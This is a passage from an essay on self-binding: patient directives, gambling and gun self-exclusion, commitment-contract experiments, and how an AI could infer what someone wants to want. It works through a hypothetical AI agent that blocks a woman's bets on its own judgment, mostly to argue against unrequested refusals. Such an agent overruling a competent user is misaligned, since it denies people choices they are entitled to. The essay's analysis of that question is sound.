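The largest study of whether patients want that power is the survey behind *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*. In October 2017 the charity Bipolar UK emailed an online questionnaire to the 20,134 people on its mailing list. Respondents were asked whether it was a good idea to make a "self-binding statement", meaning a statement that they want their advance care plan respected "even if they no longer agree with it during an episode of illness". Of the 932 respondents who reported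 a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, 719 (77%) said definitely or probably yes, 120 were neutral and 90 said no.

The researchers then asked respondents why. They analysed 565 answers, excluding those that left it unclear whether the person had understood the idea. Of the 565, 463 came from people who endorsed self-binding, 411 of whom explained that illness distorts their thinking. Only 58 mentioned practical benefits such as getting treatment or reducing risk. One anonymous respondent wrote that they wanted to die only when depressed, and that they became a different person with different thoughts.

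Sixty-five of those who gave reasons rejected self-binding, and 26 of them said that their thinking when unwell was valid. One enjoyed being manic, felt productive and made important life changes during those periods, and expected that no psychiatrist would believe it. Others accepted that their decisions might be bad but claimed the right to make them. In the terms used earlier, the supporters mostly appealed to authenticity and these opponents to sovereignty. About half of the 65 had practical worries, such as that a plan would be out of date by the time anyone used it.

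Only 5.6% of the mailing list completed the questionnaire, and that figure includes carers. People already interested in planning ahead were more likely to reply, and the respondents were mostly white British, female and well educated. The 77% is therefore not a reliable estimate for people with bipolar disorder in general. The 82% support among those who gave reasons is even less reliable, because fewer than a third of the neutral respondents gave a usable answer.

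The survey offers little evidence that people stop supporting compulsion once they have experienced it. Among respondents who gave reasons, 36% of supporters had been formally detained at least once, compared with 25% of opponents. But the group of opponents was small, and people who left services altogether because of detention may not have been on the mailing list.

The question also did not mention force. A person could want her plan respected because she used it to request early admission, or because she used it to request to stay out of hospital. Most respondents, whichever side they took, also seem to have assumed that a directive would apply only once they could no longer make decisions about treatment. Their answers support directives that take effect after a person loses capacity, but give much less support for overruling someone like the woman with her phone, who understands exactly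 what she is asking for.

The United Nations Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities has called for an end to involuntary treatment and the assessment of mental capacity, but it also says that everyone has the right to plan ahead. The 411 respondents who described distorted thinking show that many patients don't regard a finding of incapacity as an insult, though the 26 respondents show that some do. A right to make a directive need not trouble those patients as long as nobody pressures them to use it.

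### Banning oneself from gambling or from buying a gun

Gamblers can bind themselves against later choices, even ones they are capable of making. In Great Britain, a person who registers with GAMSTOP, the national scheme for online gambling, picks a minimum term of six months, one year or five years. Every online operator with a British licence must then refuse to let her gamble. She cannot shorten the term, even if she is clear-headed when she asks. After the term ends, the ban continues until she asks the scheme to lift it and waits another day.

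The operator only has to check whether her name is on the list. Nobody assesses her capacity at any stage, and no judge decides whether her wish to gamble is a lapse. This avoids arguments about her state of mind, but a woman who has thoroughly reconsidered after two months gets the same answer as one desperate to win back last night's losses.

Missouri's casino ban was stricter still. It originally lasted for life, and anyone who broke it could be charged with trespassing. Since 2012 people have been able to apply to leave after five years. But any ban works only if whoever takes the bet checks the list, and a determined gambler can go online to an unlicensed foreign site that doesn't check the British list. People who enrol may also have already decided to stop, so even if they gamble less afterwards, it is hard to know how much the ban contributed.

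Several American states let people bar themselves from buying guns. The law professor Fredrick Vars proposed the idea as a way to prevent suicide, since a suicidal crisis may pass quickly but people who attempt suicide with a gun seldom survive. Washington State passed the first such law in 2018, and Virginia and Utah followed. In Washington, a person files a waiver with a court clerk, and background checks then stop dealers from selling to her. Seven days after filing, she can revoke the waiver without needing a reason. The restriction applies at the point of sale, so it does little about a gun already in the house.

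Early enrolment was very low, as it has been for Dutch directives, probably for some of the same reasons. A person has to hear of the scheme, take seriously a danger she does not feel, and complete the paperwork while she is well.

### Safeguards

| Scheme | Check on entry | What brings it into effect | Who decides that it applies | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch self-binding directive | Independent assessment of capacity; three signatures | Circumstances described in the directive | A judge, after review by an independent psychiatrist | Same conditions as for making it, or expiry |
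| Advance choice document, England and Wales | Writer must have capacity | Loss of capacity when admission or treatment is in question | Clinicians, who must consider it but need not follow it | A capable present choice prevails |
| GAMSTOP, Great Britain | None beyond registration | Registration | Nobody; the operator checks a list | On request after the minimum term, plus one day |
| Washington's gun waiver | Filing in person with a court clerk | Filing | Nobody; the dealer runs a background check | On request, from seven days after filing |

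All four schemes require the person to take a step herself. None restricts her based only on a wish, as in version one of the betting case, or on an inference, as in version three. For example, officials don't add a gambler to the list because her losses suggest she would like to be on it, and Dutch judges don't treat a patient's regret after her last episode as a directive for the next. Each scheme also covers a limited subject. A person who bars herself from gambling can still spend her money on anything else, and a Dutch directive has to name the kinds of care it permits.

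These rules differ most over whether a capable person can be held to her earlier decision. The psychiatric rules in England do not allow it. The Dutch rules allow a patient to arrange for care before she is dangerous, but require the involvement of a judge and two psychiatrists. GAMSTOP holds capable people to their self-exclusion for up to five years without a hearing. This looks inconsistent, since giving up betting for five years through one online form seems a greater commitment than a few weeks of treatment planned with a doctor.

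Much of the difference comes from how directives and gambling bans are enforced. Enforcing a directive may require people to hold a patient down and inject her, which is an assault on her body if she was in fact capable of deciding. A gambling ban only requires a company to refuse a gambler's bets. She keeps her money and her liberty, and if she was capable, she loses a pastime. It is reasonable to require less proof for the less intrusive measure. By that standard, the woman's order to her agent belongs with the gambling ban, although the agent holds her money and a bookmaker who turns her away does not.

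The time it takes to lift a restriction also has to suit the choice being restricted. Seven days may outlast a suicidal crisis, and a person who still wants a gun after that can buy one, so Washington's rule delays her decision but leaves it to her. If a gambler wants to bet on tonight's tennis match, even a one-day delay prevents that bet and leaves her in control only of later ones. A gambling scheme therefore has to be justified by the authority of her earlier instruction, because it does more than give her time to think about the bet she wants to make now.

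In all three schemes that can hold a person to her instruction, whoever carries out the restriction does not decide whether she has really changed her mind. Dutch clinicians must go to a judge, and the bookmaker and the gun dealer only check a list. An agent that weighed the woman's reasons at half past eleven and then blocked the payment on its own judgment would have a power that none of these laws gives to the people who enforce them.

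## What experiments show about people who bind themselves

Missouri's casino ban may have helped the people who enrolled, or they may have been about to stop gambling anyway. A randomized trial can separate these possibilities. Researchers offer a restriction to a randomly chosen group, then compare everyone in that group, including those who turned the offer down, with a group that wasn't offered it. Economists have run such trials on savings, smoking, phone use and gym visits.

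Their trials bear on two claims that a defender of enforcement is likely to make. The first is that people who wish they did less of something would also ask to be bound. The second is that people who ask to be bound will be better off if someone binds them.

### Savings that the bank will not release

In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Ashraf, Karlan and Yin surveyed 1,777 present and former clients of a rural bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao. The bank then offered 710 of them, picked at random, an account that locked their savings until a date or an amount the client chose. The account paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary one, so clients got no financial reward for accepting the lock. Of those offered the account, 202 (28%) opened one. Nearly half of these were saving for a celebration, such as Christmas or the local fiesta, and a fifth for education.

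A year later, average savings had grown by 411 pesos more in the group offered the account than in the control group. That was only about $8, or 2.7% of an average household's monthly income, but it equalled roughly 81% of what clients had held before the trial. The average includes people who declined the offer, so those who opened an account presumably gained much more.

Clients who fell short of their savings goal did not forfeit any money. A client who had chosen a target amount and then stopped paying in could not withdraw her savings until she reached the target, unless she produced a hospital bill, a relative's death certificate or proof that she was moving away. Nobody used these exceptions in the first six months. Ashraf and colleagues also noticed that a client could borrow the missing sum for five minutes, withdraw her whole balance and repay the loan, but they found no sign that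 anyone had tried it.

People can want a locked savings account without wanting to restrain their own desires. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, point out that the account may have protected a client's savings from her spouse, or given her a way out of informal arrangements for sharing money with others. For example, a woman might want a locked account to keep the school fees away from her husband.

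People may also save more under an arrangement they can easily undo. Under Save More Tomorrow, an American plan that Thaler and Benartzi studied, employees agree in advance to put part of their future pay rises into retirement savings, and can change their minds by filling in a form. Ashraf and colleagues report that members typically left the arrangement alone, and that their saving rose from 3.5% to 13.6% of income over 40 months. Members had volunteered, so some might have saved more anyway. But if the plan caused much of the rise, it did so without anyone having to refuse a member's later request to leave.

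### Deposits that people can lose

The same Philippine bank sent marketers into the street to look for obvious smokers, and offered a random selection of them a harsher contract. A smoker opened an account with at least 50 pesos (about $1), and most clients could have a bank employee visit every week to collect more. The account paid no interest and allowed no withdrawals. After six months the client took a urine test for traces of nicotine. The bank returned all the money if he passed, and gave it to charity if he failed or did not take the test.

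Of the smokers who got this offer, 11% signed, staking an average of 550 pesos, about a fifth of a month's income. The offer raised the share of people who passed a test at six months by about three percentage points. Giné and colleagues put more weight on a test at twelve months, because a smoker could pass the earlier one by stopping for a few days. The later test came with almost no warning, and no deposit depended on it. Between 9% and 15% of the control group passed it, depending on assumptions about people who could not be found or refused to take it. The offer raised the rate by 3.4 to 5.7 points, a large effect given that most people declined it.

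Yet 66% of the people who signed failed to quit. Out of every hundred smokers who got the offer, then, about eleven signed and seven of those lost their deposits. The ones who failed had made fewer and smaller deposits, which limited the damage, and several said they had spent less on cigarettes before giving up the attempt. A failed attempt may also make a later one more likely to succeed. But a man who still smokes and has given up part of a month's wages is worse off in at least one way than if he had never signed. (Karlan was president of stickK.com, which offers commitment contracts online, and Zinman was on its research advisory board. Their paper discloses both facts.)

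*When Commitment Fails* (John, 2018) reports a trial involving 913 people in the Philippines, in which randomly selected low-income participants could open an account with a plan of regular instalments. Each client chose her own plan and the penalty for falling behind on it. Average bank savings rose substantially, but 55% of clients defaulted and lost money.

John suggests that clients may have chosen penalties too small to overcome their self-control problems. Suppose a woman will keep up her instalments only if missing one costs her at least 200 pesos. With a penalty of 250 pesos, she saves and never has to pay it. But if she underestimates her weakness even slightly, she may set the penalty at 150. She then misses the instalment anyway and loses 150 pesos, so she is worse off than with no penalty.

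The agent that refuses to pay a bookmaker is more like the locked account than the forfeited deposit, because the woman cannot place the bet through it and then pay a fine. If she asks a friend to place the bet instead, the agent has wasted some of her time but taken none of her money. If the agent charged her for each attempt, she would risk the same kind of loss as John's clients.

### Limits on a phone

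Phone limits are closer still to what an AI agent would do, since software enforces them. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) tested them in an experiment on social media use with 1,933 participants. According to The Hamilton Project's policy publication *Digital addiction* (2026), the researchers let some participants set daily time limits on each app. Participants usually could not override a limit on the spot. For three weeks, the researchers also paid some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their social media use.

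People who could set limits used their phones substantially less. The payments still had an effect after they stopped, which Allcott and colleagues take as evidence that social media use is habit forming. If they are right, a person held back by a limit for a few weeks may have less to resist afterwards. Technology Decisions' *Digital addiction is real* reports that participants also said they were less likely to lose sleep or use their phones to procrastinate. Participants knew whether they had the limits or the payments, so some of this may be wishful reporting, but it is evidence about their lives as well as their screen time.

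Participants in the phone trial who reached their limit lost no money, but had to stop, wait or find another screen. This makes the trial more encouraging for a defender of enforcement than the trials with deposits, and the participants' control over the terms may be part of the reason. Allcott said that, on the researchers' model, self-control problems account for almost a third of people's social media use. An agent that blocked all social media because a user complained about it would therefore mostly block use that didn't result from a self-control problem.

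### Contracts for more gym visits, and for fewer

Economists have often inferred that people who accept contracts like these know they have a self-control problem and want protection from it. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) tested this inference in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, which also identified 33 empirical studies of how many people accept such contracts. They gave an online survey to 1,248 members of a gym in a large Midwestern city, then tracked their visits for four weeks.

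The researchers offered each participant a choice between $80 with no conditions and $80 only if she went to the gym at least twelve times in the four weeks. The conditional offer can never pay more. A person who understands this would choose it only if she wanted to go more often and thought the threat of losing $80 would get her to go, or if she was so sure of going twelve times that the condition made no difference. The researchers made the same offer with thresholds of eight and sixteen visits.

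They then offered the opposite contract, in which she would receive the $80 only if she went *fewer* than twelve times, and did the same for the other two thresholds. Someone who wants to be pushed to exercise should turn these contracts down, since they would penalize her for exercising. If people accepted contracts only out of self-knowledge, few gym members would take the ones for fewer visits, and most who did would turn down the ones for more.

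Between 27% and 34% of participants accepted the contracts for fewer visits. At each threshold, people who accepted the contract for more visits were also more likely to accept the contract for fewer. A few participants may have wanted to spend less time exercising, perhaps because the gym was taking time from their work, but that would not explain why the same people tended to accept both contracts. A person can hardly be protecting herself from going both too little and too much by agreeing to lose $80 on either side of the same number.

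Carrera and colleagues explain the pattern partly by errors in valuing the contracts. People estimate the value of an unfamiliar offer imprecisely, and some overrate the conditional payment whether it rewards more visits or fewer. The researchers also note that social pressure might lead people to accept. They found that participants had not simply confused the two kinds of contract or stopped paying attention. People who expected to go well over the threshold were almost as likely to accept the contracts for fewer visits as those who expected to stay under it.

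This result shows that some acceptances were mistakes, but many people who took the contracts for more visits may have had good reasons. To find out whether people who wanted to change were more likely to accept, the researchers needed a way to measure that wish without offering a contract.

They did so by asking what people would pay for incentives. Suppose a member expects to visit eight times in the four weeks, and someone offers to raise her payment per visit by ten cents, which would bring her about eighty cents. If she already expects to go exactly as often as she would like, the raise is worth only eighty cents to her, because she is indifferent about the extra visits it prompts. If she would pay more than that, the difference shows how much she values being induced to go more often. On average, participants valued increasing their future attendance at between $1.78 and $3.00 per visit.

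This measure comes close to capturing, in money, how much people want to behave differently. It was unrelated to whether they accepted the contracts. Estimates for individuals are noisy, which could hide a relationship, but the same measure did correlate with simple indicators of how well people understood their own self-control problems. People apparently accepted the contracts for reasons other than wanting to behave differently.

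The researchers told some participants, chosen at random, how often they had visited in the past and that members of this gym tended to overestimate their future visits. These participants valued changing their behaviour more, but fewer of them took the contracts for more visits. This is reasonable, because someone who has just learned that she goes less often than she thinks has more reason to want help, but also more reason to expect to miss the target and lose the $80.

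The contracts did increase gym attendance. When the researchers randomly assigned participants to the twelve-visit condition, attendance rose by 3.51 visits. *Put a Bet on It* (Spika, Wickström Östervall and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result with self-funded contracts. In its experiment with 1,629 members of a large Stockholm gym, offering a contract with money at stake increased monthly visits and made people more likely to reach their goals. Neither result shows whether the people who signed were better off, because they also spent time and effort on the extra visits and risked losing money.

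To estimate that, Carrera and colleagues built a model of how participants weigh the present against the future. In the model, people acted as though anything in the future mattered only 55% as much as the same thing today, but believed they would treat it as mattering 84% as much. The researchers valued the long-run benefit of a visit at $9.66. On these figures, people who took the contracts lost out on average:

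| Contract | Share who accepted | Average loss per person who accepted |
|---|---|---|
| At least 8 visits | 64% | $7.91 |
| At least 12 visits | 49% | $18.69 |
| At least 16 visits | 32% | $10.51 |

Many of them missed the threshold and lost the $80. Others put off exercising early in the four weeks, then crammed in visits at the end to avoid losing the money. The estimates depend on the model, though it accurately predicted how people responded to threshold contracts that the researchers had not used to build it. The model also treats people's tendency to favor the present as an error, so it judges the contracts by what people wanted when they planned to exercise. Even by that standard, the contracts did more harm than good to those who accepted them.

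Society gained slightly in the model, because someone else could use the forfeited money. Paying everyone a fixed amount per visit did far better for the same average increase in attendance. A member who makes eleven visits is paid for all eleven, whereas under the twelve-visit contract she gets nothing. The best payment in the model was $7.54 per visit. Someone has to fund these payments, though, and a person binding herself at home usually has no one to do that. Carrera and colleagues caution that other kinds of contract, or contracts for other behaviour, might do better.

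### Whether the people who need binding ask for it

The gym members who accepted contracts may not have been the ones who most wanted to change. *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice* (Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger, 2020) examined whether the same pattern appears among grocery shoppers in two food deserts, areas where healthy food is hard to buy. Customers of two home delivery programmes chose their food in advance and later had a chance to change their orders, which many did. The researchers then offered customers the option of committing to their advance choices.

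About half of the customers chose to commit, but those whose immediate choices had departed further from their advance ones were less likely to do so. Sadoff and colleagues suggest that people with larger self-control problems are less likely to be aware of them. The option therefore appealed most to the customers who needed it least, though they also had little to lose by committing.

*Present Bias in Choices over Food and Money* (Danzer and Zeidler, 2024) reports a similar split in 3,666 lunch choices at a college canteen. People who already exercised self-control took up a commitment device as soon as they could, while those who did not take it up were biased towards the present.

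The Philippine savings trial suggests the opposite, at least for women. Ashraf and colleagues had asked clients hypothetical questions about taking a sum of money now or a larger one later. Women who were more impatient about the near future than about the distant future were more likely to open the locked account. Men showed a similar pattern, but it was not statistically significant. Sadoff and colleagues observed what people did with real food, which is better evidence of who changes their mind than answers about imaginary money. But people may well recognize some of their weaknesses better than others. They may know they find it hard to save for a fiesta, while few may notice how often they swap vegetables for snacks.

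The problem Schelling found in Ahab's case also arises in the grocery study. To judge whether committing to an order helps a customer, a researcher has to decide whether her advance choice or her immediate one shows what is good for her. Sadoff and colleagues examined welfare using advance choices, immediate choices and choices they could treat as unambiguous. A researcher who used only the advance choices could easily conclude that commitment helps, because commitment gives people what they chose in advance.

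### From a wish to a request, and from a request to a benefit

The woman in version one of the betting case has said she wishes she did not want to gamble. An agent that blocked her betting without being asked, on the assumption that most people in her position would welcome it, would be relying on poor evidence. Take-up ranged from 11% of smokers to 64% of gym members offered the easiest target, so it depends heavily on the terms. The smokers had to risk their own money, while the gym members stood to lose only $80 that the researchers had offered them. The figures also don't show how many people who sincerely wish to change would accept a restriction, because the researchers made their offers to smokers, bank clients and gym members whether or not they had such a wish.

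The gym experiment gives the most direct evidence, since it measured the wish and the request separately and found no relationship between them. The grocery study adds that people who stray furthest from their plans may be the least inclined to ask to be bound. An agent may still not be justified in binding them without a request, because someone who declines a contract may understand herself well and have worked out that she would probably fail and incur the penalty. Her refusal would then be a sensible decision about how to deal with her own weakness, and an agent that bound her anyway would overrule that decision as well as the desire she dislikes.

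In version two she has made the request, so the agent no longer has to guess. The trials give it fairly good grounds to expect that a restriction will change what she does. People who could restrict themselves saved more, quit smoking more often and went to the gym more. Whether she will be better off is much less certain, and seems to depend on what happens when the restriction fails. Most of the smokers who signed contracts with penalties, and most of John's savers, lost money and did not break the habit. People don't lose money when a lock or time limit fails, and the results for these are more encouraging, though none of the trials measured how people fare when an agent refuses their bets.

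Her request might also be a mistake, as some of the gym members' acceptances were, but she thought of the order herself, while they were responding to researchers' offers. If an agent had suggested the ten o'clock rule and she had quickly agreed, it would have weaker evidence that she wanted it. It could then tell her how often she had bet after ten in the past month, and ask again a few days later. Some people would change their minds at that point, as some of the gym members probably would have.

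If she confirms the order, it has whatever authority her sovereignty gives it, even if she is one of the people whom binding does not help, because a competent adult is entitled to make commitments that are bad for her. But an agent that refuses her on that authority cannot also assume that the refusal is doing her good. It would have to check what happens to her afterwards, including whether she has started betting somewhere else.

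## How an AI would find out what someone wants to want

To carry out the woman's order in version two of the betting case, the agent needs to know only whether tonight's request is a lapse or a change of mind, not whether she wishes she had no desire to bet. In the other two versions, the agent has only that wish to act on, which she stated in version one and it inferred in version three. An agent in this position could look at what she does, what she says she wants, how she rates an evening afterwards, and what she says when she has had time to think.

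### What behaviour leaves out

Frankfurt's willing and unwilling addicts may take their drug equally often, so a record of the doses would not show which one hated his addiction. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed that machines treat human behaviour as their ultimate source of information about human preferences. Li (2021), in *Free Will and Machines*, objects that such machines would never learn of an addict's second-order volition, since behaviour reveals only the desires a person acts on.

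This is slightly overstated, because the unwilling addict also tries to quit, and trying to quit is behaviour. In version three, the woman may have reversed her deposits because she was trying to quit, or she may just have needed the money.

The usual way of inferring preferences from choices makes the problem worse. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the most common method in machine learning, Boltzmann rationality, which assumes that people mostly choose what they prefer but sometimes slip. The probability of a choice *c* is proportional to exp(β × U(*c*)), where U(*c*) is its expected utility and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. A person chooses at random if β is zero, and almost always chooses what is better for them when β is large.

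Suppose that on thirty nights the woman thinks about betting, and on twenty of them she bets. She is twice as likely to bet as not, so the formula gives β × (U(bet) − U(no bet)) = ln 2, or about 0.69. If β is positive, U(bet) is larger than U(no bet), so a system using this method would conclude that she prefers betting and count the ten nights she held off as mistakes. It would conclude the same about a woman who bet just as often and had no regrets. The method allows for random mistakes, but not for a craving that pushes her toward betting every night.

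The equation works equally well if β is negative and U(bet) is the smaller utility. The woman then prefers not to bet, but tends to choose whichever option she likes less. That would be a strange description of a whole life, but an unwilling addict might describe his evenings in much the same way. Tan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann, who showed that a preference for simpler explanations doesn't rule out alternatives like this one, including the hypothesis that people act to frustrate their own preferences. The designer has to supply an assumption about which choices are mistakes. If the designer tells the system that bets after ten at night are mistakes, it will conclude that the woman would rather not bet after ten.

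*Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) suggests that designers could move algorithms from people's "wants" towards their "shoulds" by observing behaviour over a longer period. Over a year, the agent might see the woman close her betting account every January and reopen it every March. That would be better evidence of a conflict than one bad week, but it wouldn't show which side she favours. The article also proposes training algorithms on people who make better decisions or are in a better state, such as safer drivers or happier users. If happier users rarely gamble, an agent trained on them might refuse her bets, but it would be applying other people's standard, which she may not share.

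People also behave differently when they know that a system is learning from them. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) finds that users change their behaviour to influence what an algorithm will show them later, so what they do depends on their beliefs about the algorithm as well as on their interests. A man might click on lectures he has no desire to watch tonight because he hopes that seeing more of them will make him someone who watches them. His clicks express a higher-order desire, but a system that took them at face value would infer that he loves lectures. The woman might instead hide her higher-order desire. If she discovered that searching for advice about gambling leads the agent to refuse her bets, she could search on a friend's phone, and the agent would have less evidence of a wish she still has.

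### How engagement misleads a well-meaning platform

Even a system that tries only to benefit its users can go wrong by treating behaviour as preference. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare an online platform to a party host whose guest has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that she loves chips and refill the bowl, but she may be hoping he will put it somewhere else. If she had emptied a bowl of salad, refilling it would probably be fine.

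Their model divides a user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item in front of it. System 2 looks ahead, and decides whether to visit the platform at all. Each post or video has a probability *p* of catching system 1, and the user then moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Otherwise system 2 decides. While system 2 is still interested, an item is worth *v* to it on average, and after each item there is a probability *q* that it stays interested. Each item also costs the user *W*, the value of whatever else she could be doing. If she visits, the averages are:

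- number of items viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)
- net benefit to system 2 = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

In both lines, the first term covers the items she wanted to see, and the second covers the items she keeps viewing after she has had enough.

Suppose *v* is 2, *W* is 1, *q* is 0.8 and *p* is zero. The user views five items on average and gains 5. The platform then changes its content, and her average rises to seven items. The platform can't tell from that average whether she gains more or less than before. If the new content holds her interest for longer, so that *q* rises to 6/7, her gain rises to 7. If it is merely harder to put down, so that *p* rises to 2/3, her gain falls to 3.

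If *p* rises further to 5/6, she views ten items and gains nothing. Beyond that point, her system 2 expects a loss, so she stops visiting. If a platform steadily made its content more compulsive, its measure of success would therefore improve until the user abruptly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues think this explains why people who publicly delete their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

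In one of the model's examples, content that is harder to put down is also more enjoyable, so more of it benefits the user up to a point and then makes her worse off. A rule against compulsive content would therefore take away some things she is glad to have. The problem arises even though the platform in the model is designed only to maximize its users' welfare, so advertising isn't the cause. A browser plug-in that reordered content on the user's behalf, or an AI agent, would make the same mistake if it learned only from her activity.

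The agent might learn more from the choices that system 2 controls, such as whether to open the app at all. A person who seldom opens a betting app but stays for three hours when she does may be avoiding something she finds hard to stop. In the model, though, she might also stay away because she finds most of the content dull. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms collect other information about how users value the content, and even a small amount might help tell these two explanations apart.

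### When a reversed choice is not a lapse

An agent could also compare what a person plans with what she later does. If the woman says every morning that she won't bet tonight and then asks to bet, the reversal looks like evidence that the craving has overpowered her. Psychologists and economists have often reasoned this way. In an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen (1998), about half the participants chose a healthy snack when they ordered a week ahead. When the researchers unexpectedly let them choose again just before delivery, only about 20% took the healthy one.

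New information can produce a reversal like this without any inconsistency. In the 2021 working paper version of *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, Strack and Taubinsky imagine people who have a 20% chance of feeling overfull when the snack arrives. If they feel overfull, the healthy snack is better for them by 5 units of utility. If they don't, the unhealthy snack is better by 1. A week ahead, they don't know how they will feel, and the healthy snack has a slight advantage because 0.2 × 5 is more than 0.8 × 1. A week later, four out of five of them prefer the unhealthy snack. This looks like giving in to temptation, but they are only following their original preferences with better information.

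Strack and Taubinsky prove how hard this explanation is to exclude. The published version of *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency* (Strack and Taubinsky, 2026) covers people who have one favourite option and like the others less the further they are from it. Such a person's choices rule out consistent preferences only if she ranks some pair of options one way in advance and *always* ranks them the other way later. People are rarely that regular. If the woman plans every morning not to bet and bets on twenty nights out of thirty, she may be giving in to a craving on those nights, or she may be responding to what she learns each evening about how tired she is, whether her friends are free and who is playing.

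The working paper also shows that an estimate of someone's self-control can depend heavily on assumptions about what she learns. In its example, people plan to divide a task evenly between two dates, but on the first date they do only 45% of it on average. Economists measure this sort of procrastination by how heavily a person weighs the future against the present, with 1 meaning no bias either way. The same data gave estimates from 0.15 (extreme impatience) to 8.17 (an extreme preference for the future), depending on assumptions about what people learn, when they learn it, and how quickly extra effort becomes unpleasant.

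Adding data on who accepts a commitment contract, like those in the earlier trials, doesn't solve the problem. Economists can measure inconsistency if they can price each option in something whose value to the person stays the same, such as money she will receive far in the future. That would be hard to do for a gambler, because a heavy loss this evening may change how much she needs money next year.

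Whether people act as they planned or expected is weak evidence of which desires they would like to have, so an AI also has to avoid treating inconsistency as a sign of a higher-order desire. For example, a man may eat dessert more often than he plans to without wishing to be different, and a woman may hate her betting even though she bets exactly as often as she expects every month.

### Asking people what they would ideally want

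An AI could try asking people. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues did this in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023). They showed 898 people 52 social media posts about news articles and asked about each article, "How much do you ACTUALLY want to read this article?" and "How much would you IDEALLY want to read this article?" Participants also rated how likely they were to read each article now and how likely they were to save it for later. The researchers used these ratings to train one set of models to predict actual preferences and another to predict ideal ones.

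In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants rated 42 of the posts. The system then recommended one of ten articles they had not seen, chosen at random, by predicted actual preference or by predicted ideal preference. For many people the last two methods picked the same article, so the researchers compared them only among the 2,504 participants for whom they differed. Everyone read the recommended article in the end, including those who would have skipped it. Most of the ratings used a seven-point scale:

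| Outcome | Actual-preference article | Ideal-preference article |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read it | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would pay per month for the service | $1.84 | $2.19 |

These results show that a system can learn things by asking people about their ideals that it would miss by looking only at what they click on. They also show that people's ratings after the fact depend on what they are asked. Participants enjoyed the actual-preference articles more but felt better off after reading the ideal-preference ones. If an agent asked the woman "how was last night?", she might mention the fun she had, but if it asked "was it worth it?", she might mention the money she lost. Both answers would probably be more favorable to gambling if she had won, although her wish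 to be rid of the desire might be the same.

The system was also not very accurate about individuals. The researchers estimated that its top-ranked article was among a person's own top three out of ten at least 55% of the time, compared with 30% for a random pick. They expect that a technology company with more data could do better. This accuracy is good enough for suggesting an article, which people can ignore, but it is a poor basis for refusing someone's request.

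For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each user and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The algorithm ranked tweets largely by predicting what users would engage with. Each user then saw these tweets in random order and said, among other things, whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

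Overall, the users liked the algorithm's choices only 0.06 standard deviations more than the most recent tweets, and they liked its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations less. Those political tweets were angrier, and the algorithm's selection as a whole contained more hostility towards political opponents. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm, so time on the site was a poor guide to what users said they wanted.

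The researchers then re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by that person's own answers. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but mostly because it removed tweets by the other political side and tweets hostile to the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A larger pool of tweets might have included civil ones from opponents, which people might have welcomed. In a further test, Milli and colleagues broke ties between equally rated tweets in favour of less hostile ones, which was their own preference and not something users had asked for. This greatly reduced hostility without showing people more of their own side.

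Milli asked people what they wanted to see, which is not quite the same as what they wanted to want. A user who enjoys attacks on the other party might say she wants to see more of them and still wish she enjoyed them less. Even Khambatta's "ideally" is ambiguous. Someone might ideally want to read a long article on pensions because she wishes she were interested in pensions, because she would read it if she had a free afternoon, or because she thinks responsible people read such things.

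### Wishes people think they ought to have

A person can report a higher-order desire that she doesn't have. A man asked whether he would like to drink less may say yes because that is the expected answer. He may also believe his answer, because he thinks drinking less is good and assumes he must therefore want to. But if someone offered to take away his taste for wine tomorrow, he might be dismayed.

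The news experiment compared recommendations based on personalized predictions with recommending the same popular article to everyone. Personalizing raised people's actual desire to read the recommended article by 6.6 points on a 100-point scale, but raised their ideal desire by only 3.2 points. One explanation is that participants' ideals were more alike than their tastes. Many people may have been reporting a shared idea of what one should read, or they may have sincerely held the same ideals. Another explanation is that the models were worse at predicting ideals than tastes.

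An agent could ask the woman for the reasons behind her first answer. It could ask whether she would still want to be rid of the desire if nobody else minded her gambling, or if she could comfortably afford her losses. It could repeat these questions on several days and tell her what she has actually spent. Her answers are probably the best evidence of a higher-order desire that an agent could get. If she says she hates lying to her sister about where the money goes, the agent learns more than it would from a rating or a year of deposits.

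Reflection doesn't reliably uncover an existing preference. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often assemble a preference when someone asks for it. In a classic experiment, people judged a medical treatment more favourably when they heard how many patients survive than when they heard how many die, although the figures were equivalent. People may also express different preferences depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. So an AI that asks someone "do you wish you gambled less?" on Monday and "would you miss it?" on Tuesday may get sincere answers that support opposite conclusions.

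The economists Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden object more generally that there is no reason to believe each person contains a rational agent with consistent preferences. They argue that many behavioural economists write as if such an agent existed and psychological errors kept her from getting what she wants, so that removing the errors would reveal her true preferences. If the woman's attitude to gambling depends on her mood, her company and the wording of the question, there may be no true preference for an AI to recover.

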